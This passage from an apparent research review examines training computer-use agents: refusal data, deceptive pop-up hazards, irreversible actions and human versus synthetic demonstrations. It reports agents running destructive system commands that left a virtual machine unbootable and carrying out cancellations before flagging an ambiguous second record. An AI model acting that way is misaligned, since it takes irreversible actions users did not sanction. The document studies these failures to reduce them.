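Kang and colleagues then tried to fix this with training data. They collected 2,199 ordinary successes from Qwen3.7-Plus. They also added hazards such as deceptive pop-ups and fake websites to existing tasks, and kept 460 runs that avoided the hazard and still finished the task. Finally, they selected 81 refusals by hand. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures for the same number of training steps:

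| Training data | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary successes | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Successes and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Successes and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Successes and a larger share of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| Successes, avoided hazards and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals make up 3% of the full dataset, but without them the share of harm avoided falls from 66.3% to 13.0%. The base model could presumably already refuse and mainly lacked examples of when to do so. Replacing the examples of avoided hazards with more refusals didn't prevent any more harm, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

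Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised the OSWorld score to 54.2% and lowered the share of harm avoided by two percentage points, to 64.3%. This loss is small, but a longer run that doesn't reward stopping might cause a bigger one.

This is the strongest evidence here for any of the remedies, because the gain is large and the comparison isolates the effect of the refusals. But it applies only to harmful outcomes, so it doesn't show that the same examples would teach an agent to question an ambiguous request or give up on an impossible one.

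Impossible tasks are easy to make. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make them for agents that use text-based tools. Several agents attempt a task, and the pipeline then removes the tools that every successful run used. Developers could do something similar on a screen by disabling a menu entry that every successful run used. They would still have to check for other routes, since an agent may find a keyboard shortcut that none of the earlier runs used.

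### Actions that nobody can undo

Some models that tried to create the impossible disk partition then ran powerful system commands that left the virtual machine unable to start. The researchers could reset it, but when everything can be reset, the agent faces no consequences for deleting a file or placing an order.

Suppose an agent has to cancel an order and is 90% sure which one the user means. A correct cancellation is worth 1, and a wrong one costs L. If p is the chance that the agent is right, the average result of going ahead is

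p − (1 − p)L

In a resettable copy that scores only success, a wrong cancellation carries no penalty, so L is 0 and going ahead is worth 0.9. If a wrong cancellation in real use is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good, going ahead is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and the agent should ask first. But a training environment often has no user to answer, so asking earns no reward and the agent learns to guess.

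There is little direct evidence on this problem. Some language models seem to treat irreversible actions differently even without special training. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that might have overlooked a second record matching the user's request. In one condition, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 points more often when the action was reversible. But in another condition, in 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, it mentioned the second record too late, after it had already carried out the cancellation.

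*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents with blind users, found that many failures occurred because agents carried on instead of pausing or asking. This matters more for people who can't glance at the screen to see what the agent is doing. The study recommends rewarding agents for asking questions and for taking care with actions that are hard to check or undo, but doesn't test such rewards.

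One remedy is to penalise side effects. In 2019, reinforcement-learning researchers proposed penalising an agent for making states unreachable, so that emptying the recycle bin would incur a larger penalty than moving a file into it. MobileGym's flat 20% penalty is simpler, but it is the same for a stray bookmark as for a deleted photo album.

Kang and colleagues use a stricter rule for their hazards. The score is

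r = r_c × r_s

where r_c measures how much of the task the agent completed, and r_s is 1 if it never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did. A program checks after every step, because an agent could do something harmful and then restore the original state before the end. The team used this rule to select demonstrations, and those demonstrations raised the share of harm avoided from 6.7% to 13.0%. But the hazards were mostly deceptive content, so the result says little about ordinary irreversible mistakes, such as sending an unfinished email.

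The other remedy is to train agents to ask for confirmation. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 method that does this for sensitive actions, but it applies to agents that use structured tools rather than a screen. Penalising bad guesses may not be enough to teach agents to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared several ways to train small tool-using agents on negative examples, and none of the agents learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous. Earlier work discussed in the paper had more success with recorded conversations in which the agent asks for clarification. The equivalent for computer use would be trajectories in which the agent stops before the final click, asks a question and acts on the answer. A pipeline needs a simulated user to produce these.

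## Are the reported gains due to the synthetic data?

Developers can add pop-ups and refusals to synthetic data because they control everything in it. Some also report that synthetic data now beats human demonstrations on ordinary tasks. That claim rests mainly on two comparisons with AgentNet, the human desktop recordings behind the OpenCUA models. Jung and colleagues ran one of them with ProCUA, and Tencent's Hunyuan team ran the other in *AutoGUIWorld*:

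| | ProCUA comparison | AutoGUIWorld comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Synthetic training | 3.1 million samples, about 4,800 updates | 79,266 samples, 469 updates |
| AgentNet training | One pass through the data, 750 updates | About 350,000 samples, 686 updates |
| Synthetic result | 45.0% on OSWorld, up from 26.3% | 32.2% on ScienceBoard, up from 14.0% |
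| AgentNet result | 8–10% on OSWorld | At most 16.8% on ScienceBoard |

Training on AutoGUIWorld's synthetic data gave clearly better results than training on AgentNet's human demonstrations in OSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and macOSWorld. But the datasets also differ in tasks, software, format and size, so the scores alone don't show that machines give better demonstrations than people.

### What AgentNet's makers got from it

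The collapse to 8–10% is especially odd because Wang and colleagues, who collected AgentNet, used it to build some of the best open agents of 2025. These are their results on OSWorld-Verified, with up to 100 actions per task:

| Model | Trajectories used | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-A3B | 27,804 | 10.3% | 17.7% |
| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | 27,804 | Not given | 23.1% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 41,428 | Not given | 26.6% |
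| OpenCUA-32B | 41,428 | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | A larger set, plus 8,000 agent rollouts | 5.0% | 45.0% |

The training recipe made a large difference. Plain fine-tuning on about 27,000 trajectories produced a model that completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B, trained with the full recipe on about the same number of trajectories, completed 18.5%.

Much of the recipe is about the thoughts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for each human action. Claude first compared the screens before and after the action. Wrong or redundant actions were excluded from training, but later thoughts could refer back to them. In a smaller experiment, replacing these thoughts with simpler ones lowered the score from 15.3% to 11.5%.

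Wang and colleagues also trained on three versions of each response: the action alone, the action with a thought, and the action with a thought and a description of the screen. Training on only the action with a thought lowered the score from 18.5% to 13.1%. General text and images, such as maths problems, made up 30–60% of the training mixture, and some of the rest was for grounding. Training lasted between 2,000 and 14,600 updates, versus 750 in the ProCUA comparison.

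### Why the same recordings helped there and hurt here

The starting models were very different. Wang and colleagues mostly began with general models that could barely use a computer. The other starting model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was already a specialised agent, and its score of 26.3% was about the same as OpenCUA-7B's after all its training. Training on AgentNet may therefore have added little, while crude fine-tuning could still have overwritten its existing skills. Mixing in other data is a common way to limit such forgetting, but Jung and colleagues don't report doing this in either of their runs.

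The public version of AgentNet is also less useful than the full version for OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu. OpenCUA trained on up to about 24,000 Ubuntu tasks but could release only 5,000 of them. The smaller experiment on Claude's thoughts used a mixture closer to the public one, with 14,000 Windows and macOS trajectories and 3,000 from Ubuntu. Its scores of 11.5% and 15.3% are a fairer reference point than OpenCUA-7B's 26.6%, and 8–10% is less surprising compared with them.

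The score is still very low, given that an agent that declared every task impossible would get about 7%, because roughly 27 of OSWorld's tasks are impossible. A problem with converting the click coordinates may be partly responsible. AgentNet records clicks as fractions of the screen, while ProCUA uses absolute coordinates. A click at (0.988, 0.081) on a 1920 × 1080 screen means the pixel (1897, 87), near the top right. If a program treated those fractions as pixels, it would click in the top-left corner instead.

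There is no evidence that this happened. But Jung and colleagues don't explain how they converted the coordinates, which version of the thoughts they used, or whether they skipped the actions that Claude marked as wrong. Any of these choices could have lowered the score.

They blame the data's limited diversity, lack of complex tasks across applications, and annotation errors. The point about applications is weak. GPT-4o classified 30.6% of AgentNet's tasks as needing several applications or websites, while 26.1% of the ProCUA trajectories that Jung and colleagues profiled used more than one application. The measures differ, but they provide no evidence that ProCUA has a larger share of tasks across applications. Annotation errors are a more plausible explanation, since Wang and colleagues deliberately let annotators make mistakes and relied on Claude to find them.

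### What training length can't explain

ProCUA's full run had more than six times as many updates as the AgentNet run, but the diversity test described earlier allows a closer comparison. In that test, UI-TARS scored 27.3% after about 700 updates on ProCUA data with no special selection. It scored 8–10% after 750 updates on AgentNet. Training length can't explain that gap of 17 to 19 points. The remaining rise to 45.0% came with a longer run on more data.

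After 700 updates, training on ProCUA had raised UI-TARS's OSWorld score by only about one point, or about four tasks. Training on either dataset lowered the score at first, so the question is why the model then recovered on ProCUA but not on AgentNet. Trouble adapting to a new format would explain this at least as well as bad demonstrations would.

Wei and colleagues' ANCHOR experiment supports this reading. With equal numbers of trajectories, training on AgentNet caused no collapse. Synthetic data with goals written from the opening screenshot, which is roughly ProCUA's approach, did better by only two or three tasks. A 35-point gap must therefore be due in large part to something other than whether humans or machines produced the demonstrations.

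Training length is an even weaker explanation for AutoGUIWorld's lead, because the AgentNet run had more updates, 686 against 469. The synthetic run used batches of 512, so it made three passes through its data. If the AgentNet run used the same batch size, it made only one pass, but it still trained on about 350,000 samples, against 238,000 for the synthetic run, counting repeats. The repetition may have helped the model learn AutoGUIWorld's format.

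### Practice on the test's own desktops

ProCUA's most obvious advantage is its overlap with the benchmark. Jung and colleagues drew some of its desktops from the starting setups of *OSWorld* tasks, so the student had probably been trained on many of the desktops it was later tested on.

The goals were new, but a desktop prepared for one task tends to suggest that task. If a spreadsheet has gaps in one column, a model generating goals may well propose filling them in. Jung and colleagues don't say whether they checked for goals that resemble OSWorld's, or how much of ProCUA came from these desktops. Retraining without those trajectories would show how much they mattered. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, made sure that no AgentNet tasks overlapped with OSWorld's.

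Some training sets include altered versions of benchmark tasks. The public dataset *Lite.OSWorld v1*, for example, has rows adapted from particular OSWorld tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the teacher. In one row, the task is to turn on Chrome's Do Not Track setting. An agent can learn useful skills from such data, but a high OSWorld score afterwards is weak evidence that it can do unfamiliar tasks. The dataset labels the source of these rows, so other researchers can remove them.

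*AutoGUIWorld* also has an option to adapt tasks from a benchmark, for example by drawing a first screen with the required application open. The Hunyuan team doesn't say whether it used this option for the training set. The model got worse at OSWorld's Chrome tasks, which would be surprising if the data contained many adapted versions of them. But the team could still have adapted tasks for other programs.

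Even without shared desktops, ProCUA would suit OSWorld better than AgentNet does. Nearly half of ProCUA's labelled trajectories use LibreOffice and another fifth combine several applications, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that OSWorld consists mostly of these two kinds of task. Almost four-fifths of AgentNet's public recordings come from Windows and macOS. Wang and colleagues found that Ubuntu recordings helped more on OSWorld, while Windows and macOS recordings helped more on the Windows benchmark.

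An advantage of automation is that it can produce data for particular software. But a company could also pay people to record LibreOffice tasks on Ubuntu, so this advantage doesn't show that machine-generated demonstrations are better than human ones.

Recording length is a less convincing explanation. ProCUA's trajectories average 29.7 steps and AgentNet's 18.6, but OpenCUA-72B's successful runs on OSWorld averaged 17. AgentNet's recordings are therefore long enough to demonstrate many of these tasks.

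### Different settings at test time

AutoGUIWorld avoids some of these problems by starting both runs in its comparison from the same model and testing them on the same four benchmarks. However, only the AgentNet model wrote out its reasoning before each action during testing.

It is hard to know which model this favoured. Extra reasoning often helps, so it may have narrowed the gap, but it could also have hurt if it did not match what the model had learned. Test settings can matter a lot, since *CUA-Gym* reports a much higher score than *AutoGUIWorld* for the same starting model.

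The team also measured the starting model only with reasoning turned off, and used that score as the baseline for both runs. We therefore don't know whether training on AgentNet helped or hurt. On ScienceBoard, the best AgentNet checkpoint solved about 24 of 143 tasks and the starting model solved 20, but the extra reasoning might account for the difference. The team could resolve this with fairly little extra work by testing all three models with reasoning on and off.

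### Learning from a stronger agent

The synthetic data in these comparisons also comes from a much stronger model. Kimi-K2.5 performed every ProCUA task, and UI-TARS learned to reproduce its reasoning and actions. This is *distillation*, the transfer of skill from a strong model to a weaker one. A 7-billion-parameter model can gain a lot from it, since the best general models score above 80% on Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard.

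Jung and colleagues don't report Kimi-K2.5's own OSWorld score under the same conditions or train a student on a weaker agent's runs. Either would help show how much of the gain depends on the teacher. Other experiments suggest that the teacher matters. In CUA-Lite, for example, the teacher's reasoning clearly helped only when the teacher was strong. A student can occasionally beat its teacher, as PC Agent-E did, but PC Agent-E also learned from human trajectories.

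AgentNet also involves distillation, because Claude wrote its thoughts. But Claude had to explain clicks that a human annotator had already made. The annotator may have chosen a menu out of habit or from memory, and Claude had to invent a reason from the screenshots. Kimi-K2.5 wrote its reasoning first and then acted on it, using the same abridged history that the student would receive, so its actions should be easier for a student to predict. Machine demonstrations would have this advantage even if a person and a machine were equally good at the task.

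Kimi-K2.5 also uses the keyboard more. Clicks make up about 41% of the actions in ProCUA and 63% in AgentNet. Jung and colleagues argue that shortcuts and typing are more reliable than precise clicks. This makes sense, particularly for a small model with imperfect grounding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most efficient methods.

For a university group that wants a better 7B agent, distillation is a good reason to use synthetic data. The source of the gain matters more to the companies with the best agents, because they have no stronger agent to copy. If most of ProCUA's gain came from its teacher, the same pipeline would help these companies much less.

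### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would give ProCUA's desktops and goals to people. The virtual machines already exist, and anyone can reset them. Giving AgentNet's desktops and goals to a model would be much harder, because AgentNet's annotators worked on their own computers, and nobody can restore those to the state they were in.

Researchers could then train the same model on four versions of the data:

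| Who performs the task | Who writes the thoughts |
|---|---|
| People | Kimi-K2.5, afterwards |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Kimi-K2.5, afterwards |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Kimi-K2.5, before each action |
| A weaker agent | Kimi-K2.5, afterwards |

Comparing human runs with Kimi-K2.5 runs, both with thoughts written afterwards, would isolate the effect of who performs the task. Comparing the two Kimi-K2.5 versions would show whether writing the thought before the action helps. Training on the weaker agent's runs would test distillation. If the student learned almost as much from them as from Kimi-K2.5's runs, the teacher's skill at the tasks would matter less than it seems.

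Everything else should stay the same, including the coordinates, history format, number of updates and test settings. Researchers should repeat the experiment with UI-TARS and with a general model, since AgentNet's apparent value depends so much on the starting model. They should also run it once on only the tasks that every actor completed, and once on all the successful runs. The smaller set allows a fair comparison of the demonstrations, but it leaves out the tasks that only people can do, which may be the best reason to pay for human data.

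The test should use software that appears in neither ProCUA nor AgentNet, so that no version benefits from familiar menus. The programs could come from *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), a framework for turning any software into an environment where an agent can work. To reliably detect a five-point difference between two scores near 30%, researchers would need over 1,000 tasks, or somewhat fewer if they compare results task by task. They would also need several training runs for each version.

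The human recordings would be one of the cheaper parts. AgentNet cost about $32,000 for 22,625 tasks, or about $1.40 per task, including the cost of generating thoughts with Claude. At that price, 5,000 new demonstrations would cost about $7,000.
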